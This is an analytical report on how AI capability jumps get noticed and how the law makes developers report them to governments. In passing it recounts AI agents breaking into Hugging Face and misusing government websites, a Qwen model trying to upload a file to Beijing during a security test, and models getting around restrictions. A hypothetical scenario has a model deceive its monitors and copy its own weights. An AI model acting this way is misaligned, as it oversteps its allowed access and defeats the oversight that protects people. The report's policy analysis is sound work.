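Transluce, an outside body, probably saw something that OpenAI had not, but this isn't certain. OpenAI said that it was reviewing Transluce's report, and it may have known about some of the activity without disclosing it. Transluce also found agents misusing websites of the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and five states, but could not clearly tie all of this to OpenAI. Outsiders who see what an agent did to a website can't check a developer's logs to find out whether the agent belonged to that developer.

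A competitor can also act as an evaluator. On 23 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere ran a routine security test on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cohere asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), the model instead inventoried the machine it was running on and tried to upload a test file to a server in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox blocked the upload. The story was public within three days.

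Cohere sells its own models to governments, so it could gain if officials became wary of free Chinese ones. Some critics argued that its method had steered the model towards this behaviour. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without such steering, and it published raw records so that others could try to reproduce it. It acknowledged that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and that only Alibaba could say whether it was deliberate or left over from training. Alibaba had not responded when the story came out.

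### Users

Users usually get only the finished model, with its safeguards on, but there are a great many of them and they try very different things. Suppose that each person has a chance q of trying the right thing and recognising the result. If n people use the model independently, the chance that at least one of them discovers the ability is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person has a one in 100,000 chance of finding an ability, a test team of 50 has about a 0.05% chance of finding it, and a million users are almost certain to. Even if each tester were 100 times more likely than a user to try the right thing, the team's chance would be only about 5%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar point. Anderljung and colleagues quote him as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to "a million people" before discovering some of what it can do.

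The formula explains why users can notice a jump before experts do, but q can be zero. If only a virologist could tell whether an answer was right, q would be zero for people without that training, and adding a million of them would not make the jump more likely to be noticed.

Users have little to lose by posting a discovery and may gain attention. They also post their best examples, and few compare the new model with an old one. Two discoveries made after GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning came to light show how much this matters.

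#### Chess, September 2023

On 18 September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of chatting. At 23:27 UTC that day, Slatton (2023) posted that it could play chess at around 1800 Elo, a rating well above that of most people who play online.

Slatton had earlier failed to get GPT-4 to play chess well. He hoped for about 1000 Elo and gave it long instructions, descriptions of the board and prompts to reason step by step, but GPT-4 lost badly to a program that looks only one move ahead. This time, following another user's tip, he gave the new model only a list of moves in the notation that chess databases use, laid out like a grandmaster's game. The model beat the chess program Stockfish at a setting he estimated at 1700 Elo and lost respectably at one he estimated at 2000. Another user had the model play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against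 GPT-4, and found that 99.7% of its roughly 8,000 moves were legal.

In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) says he doesn't know why the model learned to play well, but he gives a likely explanation. Most games people post online are good, so predicting the next text usually means predicting a good move. Carlini tested this by giving the model the same positions with two histories, one from a real game and one made of legal but absurd moves. The model imitated whichever kind of player the prompt suggested. With the absurd history, it did only half as well on chess puzzles, and when he opened with a joke attack, it replied with an equally bad joke move.

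In 2023, Carlini heard about the chess ability from people on the internet and wrote about it four days after the release. In February 2026, he tried out Mythos during Anthropic's internal review and was among the first to have evidence of its capabilities.

Users were the first to tell the public about the new model's chess, but OpenAI may have had evidence earlier. Someone had already claimed that GPT-4 played at a rating of around 1800, and regretted that nobody had published anything about it. Six months before the release, somebody added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations. According to Willison (2024), an OpenAI paper reported in December 2023 that GPT-4's training text included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. Someone at OpenAI had therefore thought about chess when preparing the data. None of this shows that anyone there tested the new model's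 chess before releasing it.

A forum post called *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had already argued that ChatGPT could play at a rating of around 1000 if prompted correctly. Its writer later added that this understated the ability, and put gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1800 to 2000. Each discovery by users had set only a lower bound on how well the models could play.

#### Locating photographs, April 2025

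OpenAI announced o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Both could crop, rotate and zoom in on pictures while reasoning about them, and could search the web. *The latest viral ChatGPT trend is doing reverse location search from photos* (2025) reported that by the next day, users on X had found that o3 was good at identifying the city, landmark or even restaurant in a photograph from small visual clues. It also noted that OpenAI's safety report for the two models didn't address this ability. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) credited the discovery to users pushing the models' limits.

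Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* traces the craze for locating photos with ChatGPT to an example in OpenAI's own announcement. If that is right, OpenAI published the evidence itself, and users then recognised that strangers could use the ability to find people. The same article relays a finding that o3 was not much better at locating photos than GPT-4o, which had been public since May 2024. So the ability may have been available for 11 months before it attracted much attention, and o3 may not have been a jump.

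Later that month, Sam Patterson, a strong player of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a picture was taken, ran a careful test of five rounds against o3 (Willison, 2025). The model guessed better in only two rounds but won narrowly overall because its good guesses were closer. Patterson also planted false GPS coordinates in some pictures, and the model detected that a location in suburban Bangkok didn't fit an Andean landscape. Five rounds against one player can't show how much better o3 was than its predecessor, which is the comparison needed to identify a jump.

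Users can also be slow to notice. Anderljung and colleagues recount that it took years after GPT-3's release for a user to discover that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Hardly anyone would type that string by chance, so any single use was very unlikely to reveal the problem.

### Governments

Governments can test models before release if companies agree, and their intelligence agencies have sources that nobody else does. Governments are also well placed to judge what an ability means for banks or power stations. But what one agency knows may not reach another, and officials have reasons to keep quiet. For example, an agency that hacks other countries can use a new hacking skill itself. Nolan recalls that in 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that many people believe the US National Security Agency had developed, and that criminals later used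 some of the code.

The US government learned what Mythos Preview could do from its developer, Anthropic. An Anthropic official told Bloomberg that the company had briefed senior government officials on the model's full abilities, for both attack and defence, before its limited release on 7 April 2026. Staff from CISA and from CAISI, the government's testing centre, took part. Cyber Daily quoted Anthropic's Jack Clark as saying the company's position was that "the government has to know about this stuff".

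The date of the first warning is uncertain. On 10 April, Nolan wrote, citing Axios, that Anthropic had warned officials at least a month earlier. But the Axios report describing the warnings came out on 29 March, only 12 days before Nolan wrote. If "a month" is right, officials knew within about two weeks of 24 February, when wide internal use began. If only the Axios date is reliable, they knew within 33 days.

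Senior government officials then recognized the jump quickly. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders and urged them to use the model to find weaknesses in their systems. A week later, the government's chief information officer emailed technology chiefs at Cabinet departments to prepare them to use a version of it. Axios reported that by 21 April the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it, while CISA, which had lost more than a third of its staff, had no access. By 6 July, CISA was scanning government code with it, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

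State officials were further from the source. California's cybersecurity center, Cal-CSIC, published a bulletin on the model on 28 April, three weeks after the announcement. The bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), dates the preview to 14 April, a week after the actual date.

Governments outside China had no advance briefing about DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open parameters on 20 January 2025. Like everyone else, they could learn about it by reading the announcement or trying the model. The best-known official reaction came on 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% and President Trump described the release as a wake-up call for American industry. This was seven days after the release and more than two months after DeepSeek had shown a preview version. Some officials had probably been following the company for longer, so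 the seven days measure only how long top leaders took to react publicly. The fall in share prices seems to have drawn more attention from politicians than any test score did.

### Employees, journalists and victims

Employees see how a model behaves over weeks of real work, and may recognise a problem that their employer hasn't accepted. But an individual employee may see only part of the evidence, and can lose their job for speaking out. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought that AI's power was growing faster than humans' ability to control it. Business Today's *Stop training new models*, which summarises the story, adds that the unreleased models were reportedly far more capable than public ones. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased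 AI models*, some insiders wanted training to stop and others thought the problem could be fixed.

These sources told the public about a gap between internal and released models that the companies had only partly described. But they gave too few dates or measurements for anyone to calculate a delay. The most concrete example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, which an Anthropic mathematician reportedly presented with the help of an unreleased Claude. Other mathematicians can check a proof, so it is better evidence of ability than an anonymous source's impression. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow or hold back releases even at a cost.

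Journalists are rarely the first to have evidence, but they can be the first to tell the public. The best example is Fortune's discovery of the Mythos draft on 26 March 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, reports that the magazine asked a Cambridge security researcher to assess the exposed files and told Anthropic about them on the day it published the story. Publishing gives a journalist an exclusive but risks a source's goodwill. Journalists usually can't test the model themselves, so Fortune reported Anthropic's own assessment of its model and could not confirm it.

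A victim sees the effects of an ability on its own systems, without access to the model. Hugging Face caught its intruders within days because it had good monitoring, and it had a strong reason to warn others. Companies that depend on customers' trust may prefer to stay silent. A failed attack also leaves the target with little to notice. The Department of Education told Huamani and Burke that its reviews had found no evidence that the attempt Transluce described had any impact.

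### Counting the cases

The table sorts 20 cases from 2020 to 2026 by who first held evidence. It counts employees as part of the developer.

| First to hold evidence | When it came to light | Cases | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (5) | Before release or in internal use | Hacking skill of Mythos Preview and of GPT-6 Astra; DeepSeek-R1's reasoning; Anthropic's faster progress; OpenAI's long-running model getting around restrictions | Up to about six months for Anthropic's progress, unknown for the rest |
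| Developer (1) | During training and testing | OpenAI's agents and their message board | About two weeks |
| Developer (4) | Afterwards | Anthropic's models breaching outside organisations; an OpenAI model's file upload; OpenAI's agents sharing files; OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | About three months for the breaches, at least four and a half for the upload, unclear for the rest |
| Users (2) | After release | GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning; GPT-3 on the Word in Context test | Two months or less for step-by-step reasoning, months for Word in Context |
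| Users or developer (2) | On or just after release | Chess; locating photographs | A day or less after release, possibly much longer if older models had the skill |
| Attackers (1) | After release | The hacking campaign of 2025 | Unknown |
| Victim (1) | During a developer's tests | The break-in at Hugging Face | Five days or less |
| Outside evaluators (2) | Afterwards, or during an outside test | The attempt on the Department of Education; the Qwen upload | Unclear for the first, about a day for the second |
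| Unclear (2) | Afterwards | The Medicare incident; the Google incident | Six to 11 weeks until OpenAI knew about Medicare, unclear for Google |

Developers were the first to notice in ten of the 20 cases, or 14 if they were also first in the disputed and unclear ones. Governments and journalists were never first. In eight of the developers' ten cases, the developer was also the first to tell the public. In the other two, Fortune revealed Mythos Preview and outside researchers revealed the German wiki.

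Nine of the cases concern an ability rather than a behaviour. Developers noticed first in all four that came to light before release (Mythos Preview, Astra, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's speedup), but almost nobody else could have noticed an ability at that stage. Developers were not clearly first in any of the five that came to light on release or afterwards.

The tally supports only rough conclusions. Even if the 20 cases were a random sample, ten out of 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 27% to 73%. They aren't random, and 13 involve OpenAI's models, which may be partly because OpenAI searched millions of old records and published some of what it found. Because a company that never looks has nothing to report, the tally shouldn't be read as a ranking of companies.

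Developers also supplied most of the evidence about themselves. In roughly seven of their ten cases, outsiders know who noticed and when mainly because the company or its staff told them. A developer might honestly date its discovery to the day a manager heard about it, even if an engineer had seen something weeks before.

Missing cases could skew the count either way. Suppose that developers discovered 100 surprising abilities and disclosed 25, while users discovered 20 and posted 15. Developers would then account for 63% of the publicly known discoveries but 83% of all discoveries. If attackers had also discovered 80 and disclosed none, the developers' true share would be 50%. Nobody knows the real disclosure rates. Abilities that nobody has discovered yet are also missing, which makes the delays in the table look shorter.

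### Early access against mass use

Developers have the first opportunity to notice a capability jump. They have each model before anyone else, can remove its safeguards and retrain it, and have months to study it. Some people conclude that developers are nearly always first to notice, and the Mythos and Astra cases fit that view well. But developers can miss what a model can do. For example, OpenAI had the first chance to get a good result from GPT-3 on the Word in Context test, and its paper reported a score no better than chance.

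Some people expect mass use to reveal unexpected abilities because a million users will try things that a test team of 50 can't imagine. On this view, an ability that nobody thought to test for will come to light only after release. GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning fits this view well. The chess and photograph examples fit it less well than they first appear to, because OpenAI had at least thought about chess and may have demonstrated the photograph skill itself. Mass use also can't reveal an ability when the model never leaves the company, or when the developer's safeguards block the relevant requests.

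Who notices first depends on the kind of ability. Developers are likely to be the first to notice skills that are already on a list of dangers, are expensive to test, and need an expert or a secure machine to check, such as finding unknown flaws in a browser. Users are likely to be the first to notice skills that cost almost nothing to try and that an ordinary person can recognise at once, such as winning a game of chess or naming the street in a holiday photo. A developer may have evidence of these skills but not think it worth mentioning.

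The worrying gap is in skills that no one has listed for testing and that only an expert can recognise. Suppose a model were extraordinarily good at finding loopholes in tax law. A safety team would have no particular reason to test for this, and most users couldn't tell a real loophole from a plausible mistake. The first person to recognise the skill might well be a tax adviser, who would have a strong reason to keep it to herself.

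## How and when governments are told

Governments were not clearly the first to hold evidence in any of the 20 cases, so what officials know about an unexpected ability usually depends on someone telling them. A rule that obliges developers to do so has to specify a trigger, the event after which they must report. There are three main kinds:

- **Harm.** Something has gone wrong, such as a model helping to shut down a power station.
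- **A formal criterion.** The model has passed a set amount of training compute, or the company is about to release it.
- **Discovery.** Someone has found that the model has a dangerous ability, although nothing has gone wrong.

A capability jump found by testing fits only the discovery trigger, and existing laws rely almost entirely on the other two. Here are the main duties in California, New York and the European Union:

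| Trigger | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or another listed incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from learning of the model's involvement |
| Formal criterion | Public report at release | Public report at release, and a filing that identifies the company | Notice within two weeks of meeting the criterion, and a detailed report by release |
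| Discovery of a dangerous ability | No specific duty, but it may appear in a three-monthly summary | No specific duty, but it may appear in a three-monthly summary | No fixed deadline |

### Reports after harm

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

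1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by its scale, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, and by its cause, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
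4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Deception is the only kind of incident that qualifies without any harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they injured no one and caused nowhere near $1 billion in damage, as far as is known. The break-in would therefore probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the required way.

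New York uses the same four definitions but sets a shorter deadline. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did, according to the bill published by the New York State Senate. The "reasonable belief" wording prevents a company from postponing the deadline by delaying its own determination. It is less clear whose knowledge counts. An OpenAI team saw the agents' message board in late May, well before the company's leaders understood what it meant, and lawyers could dispute whether "the developer" had learned the facts by then.

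When detection is slow, it matters whether a reporting deadline runs from the incident or from its discovery. An analysis from the California State Assembly described SB 53's deadline as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted law counts from discovery. Anthropic's models had breached outside organisations about three months before anyone noticed. If those breaches had qualified as incidents and the deadline had run from the event, the report would have been overdue before Anthropic knew about them. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it gives a company no reason to read its logs sooner.

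The EU's deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which is one way for developers to comply with the AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Companies that sign the code must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). They have two days after learning that their model was involved in a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

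The Hugging Face break-in fits the five-day category much better than it fits California's definitions. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July if the code applied. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

California may share the reports it receives with the federal government or other state agencies, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's regulator also has authority to pass reports on, but neither state has to. Ordinary incident reports go to the state or to Brussels, so these rules would not have guaranteed that Australia heard about the Medicare incident. The public must wait longer, because both states exempt the reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, California from 2027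 and New York from 2028.

### Reports triggered by a formal criterion

Training compute is convenient for regulators because developers can count it, and usually plan it, before anyone knows what the model can do. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52(1) of the AI Act gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets that criterion or the provider learns that it will.

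The code of practice then requires a signatory to confirm its safety framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The signatory must give the AI Office access to the framework within five business days of confirming it. By release, it must supply a Model Report with test results and the reasons it considers the risks acceptable. If the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days late, provided the signatory sends an interim one without delay.

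The company must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built. The estimate could warn officials of an expected advance, but an unexpected jump would by definition make it wrong.

Officials learn from a compute notice that a large model exists, but not necessarily that it has surprising skills. The notice also doesn't capture gains from better scaffolds, because these leave the training compute unchanged. Notices may also become less informative as they become more common. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

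New York requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew the statement at least every two years. It lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but not its models or their abilities.

Both states also require a public report when a developer deploys a new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so giving it to a few business partners counts, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that keeps its best model for its own staff does not have to publish a report on it under this rule.

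### When a developer only finds an ability

California's legislature had unexpected abilities in mind when it passed SB 53. It wrote in the law's opening findings that timely incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But an ability can emerge months before any incident, and the law has no deadline that starts when someone discovers a new ability.

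Large developers must send California and New York confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, while in New York the regulator must agree to it. The summaries can include a newly found ability only after the developer has assessed the risk it creates.

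Companies can also make their own promises legally binding, because both states require large developers to comply with their published safety frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to notify the government within two days of finding a listed ability, failing to do so would be a violation. New York's penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones give companies another reason to promise little.

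New York's regulator may be able to go further without a new law, since it can consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. No one has tested whether this power covers a deadline for reporting new abilities. Federal policy could also override the states. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Hochul first signed the RAISE Act barely a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at taking control of AI regulation from the states.

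### Models used only inside the company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the rules miss. It compares the EU rules, the two state laws and a proposed federal law, and finds three gaps.

One problem is unclear scope. The California and New York laws explicitly mention internal use and require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". A company could give a model to 20 engineers, then 200, then let it run experiments overnight, with no obvious point at which extensive use began.

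Internal models change continuously. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, giving it new tools and more training on the company's own code. By March it may be much more capable, but the company can treat each change as too small to disclose. The EU code helps by tying reassessment to material changes in capability, but the company decides which changes are material.

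The third is that regulators can't see what they are supposed to regulate. Unlike released models, internal ones usually leave no traces in user complaints, news stories or outside research. The states receive summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to verify them. The federal bill would let officials demand code and model parameters, but they would have to know which company to ask. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a system left the developer's custody.

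Kwon and Casper trace these gaps to product regulation, where a company finishes a product and then sells it. An internal model can be a finished tool and an experiment at the same time, so a strict rule might burden ordinary research, while a loose one would be easy to evade. Companies also have real secrets to protect, and competition gives them reasons to start using powerful models quickly.

The position in Europe is less settled. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, treats it as an open question whether the Act covers internal use at all. The argument that it does runs roughly like this:

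1. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use".
2. The rules for general-purpose models refer only to models placed on the market.
3. But Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
4. Staff nearly always use a model through such a system, with tools and access to company files. Most models in internal use are therefore covered.

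Opponents can point to Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service, and Article 2(6), which excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper, drawing on an earlier version of Pistillo's work, reply that Article 2(8) no longer applies once a model is deployed, even internally, and that using a model to speed up commercial AI development isn't purely scientific research.

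This reading seems reasonable. But if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, a signatory should arguably owe the AI Office a Model Report at that point too. Yet Kwon and Casper expect European regulators to receive mainly the high-level framework for internal models, because the code ties Model Reports to market placement. A company's lawyers would presumably argue for the narrower duty.

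### Voluntary routes

Testing agreements can let governments learn of a discovery even when no law requires the developer to report it. The UK and US testing institutes may find a dangerous ability in an unreleased model through their own tests, or the developer may tell them about it. Whether and how soon they learn depends on which models companies share and when. If an agency first gets a model a week before release, its tests may find an ability that the developer has known about for two months.

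Developers can also tell governments voluntarily. Anthropic warned US officials about Mythos Preview within 33 days of starting wide internal use in February 2026. That was probably sooner than officials would have heard under the law, because a summary required every three months could have come as late as the end of May, seven weeks after the public announcement.

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor with good access might learn of a new ability early, but the accord would not legally require the company to tell the government.

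### A dangerous discovery on a Monday

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, a tester watches an unreleased model take control of a replica of a city's water system. By noon it has done so in four out of five attempts. Staff have used the model for ordinary work for two weeks, and it has harmed nobody. The company is large enough to be covered by both state laws, has signed the EU code, and sent its last quarterly summaries on 15 January. It has made no promise of its own to report such findings.

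| Time since the discovery | Date | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | Monday 1 February, 9 a.m. | Nothing about telling a government |
| 24 hours | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Nothing, because the states' emergency rule needs an incident |
| 48 hours | Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Nothing, because no real infrastructure has failed |
| 72 hours | Thursday, 9 a.m. | Nothing, because New York's rule also needs an incident |
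| 5 days | Saturday 6 February | Nothing, because the model has attacked only a replica |
| 14 days | 15 February | Nothing new, if the company has already sent the EU its compute notice |
| 15 days | 16 February | Nothing, because California's ordinary deadline needs an incident |
| 73 days | 15 April | Send both states summaries that cover the ability, if the company has assessed the risk from internal use |
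| 164 days | 15 July | Send those summaries now, if the assessment wasn't ready in April |
| Release, if it happens | Unknown | Publish a report and give the AI Office a Model Report |

The company doesn't have to tell any government about the discovery for at least ten weeks. If discoveries happen at random times in a three-month reporting cycle, the average wait is about six weeks, plus any time the assessment adds. The EU code might lead to earlier notice if the finding undermined the company's safety framework. The company would then have to reassess the framework and give the AI Office any update within five business days of confirming it. But the code sets no fixed deadline for the reassessment, and an updated framework may not describe the model's new skill.

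The company does have one relevant duty from Monday morning. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Its spokesperson would therefore take a legal risk by announcing on Tuesday that none of its models could threaten infrastructure, and it would be safer to say nothing.

On Monday, the model's capabilities created no reporting deadline. Suppose that on Wednesday morning, with the same capabilities, it deceives its monitors during ordinary work to gain access to a live control system, and staff discover this at once. If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must tell New York by Saturday morning and California by 18 February, even though nobody is hurt. If the model also copies its own parameters to an outside server, the developer must tell the EU within five days, by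 Monday 8 February.

An employee could tell the state sooner. Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's law has no equivalent protections.

### Coordinated disclosure

In 2024, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposed a system for reporting dual-use capabilities, which people can use for both good and harm. They modelled it on how security researchers privately report software flaws so that they can be fixed before attackers find out. A "finder", such as a developer or an outside tester, would send evidence of a dangerous ability to a government coordinator. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can analyse the threat and respond.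 Reporting could be voluntary, mandatory or a mixture.

In the water system example, the discovery itself would trigger a report. If lawmakers combined the proposal with New York's 72-hour deadline, the coordinator would know by Thursday morning and could alert water companies that week. Under the existing rules, the companies might hear nothing before April.

The proposal would shorten the disclosure delay but could lengthen the detection delay, because a company that must report every dangerous ability it finds has a reason to look less hard. A reporting duty would therefore work better alongside a duty to test. The EU code already calls for signatories to do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours and emergent properties, and lighter tests throughout a model's life.

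#### False alarms

Officials could receive more warnings than they can handle. Suppose developers run 200 tests for dangerous abilities in a year, and the ability is present in five cases. If the tests catch 90% of those cases and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, they produce about 14 alarms, only four or five of them real. If every alarm led to an emergency meeting, officials would soon stop paying attention.

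Fourteen phone calls a year would be manageable, though. The first report could be short and state how sure the developer is, and a fuller one could follow. Existing incident rules work this way. Both states let developers amend their reports, and the EU code lets them record what they don't yet know. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that, under the code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but that this may not hold in practice. A similar principle for discoveries would make companies less afraid to report early.

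#### Commercial secrecy

A report could reveal how far ahead a company is, or hint at how it got there. Kwon and Casper take this concern seriously but point out that regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals see confidential information without publishing it. A first warning also requires less confidential information than a full investigation. To protect a water system, for example, officials need to know which equipment the model can attack, how reliably, and who can use the model, but not how it was trained. Checking the company's claim independently would require more, probably including access to the model, and most of the conflict over secrecy is likely to arise at that stage.

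#### Spreading knowledge of the ability

Even a vague warning can tell an attacker where to look, as Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview may have done.

The coordinator could limit this by telling each defender only what it needs to know. But secrecy can leave defenders unprepared, as when CISA spent weeks without access to Mythos Preview while other agencies used it. The right balance depends on how quickly defenders can act. If a software company can fix a flaw in two days, a short private warning helps a lot and has little downside. But if thousands of water companies would need a year to replace their equipment, the coordinator would have to tell so many people that the secret would probably get out long before the companies finished.
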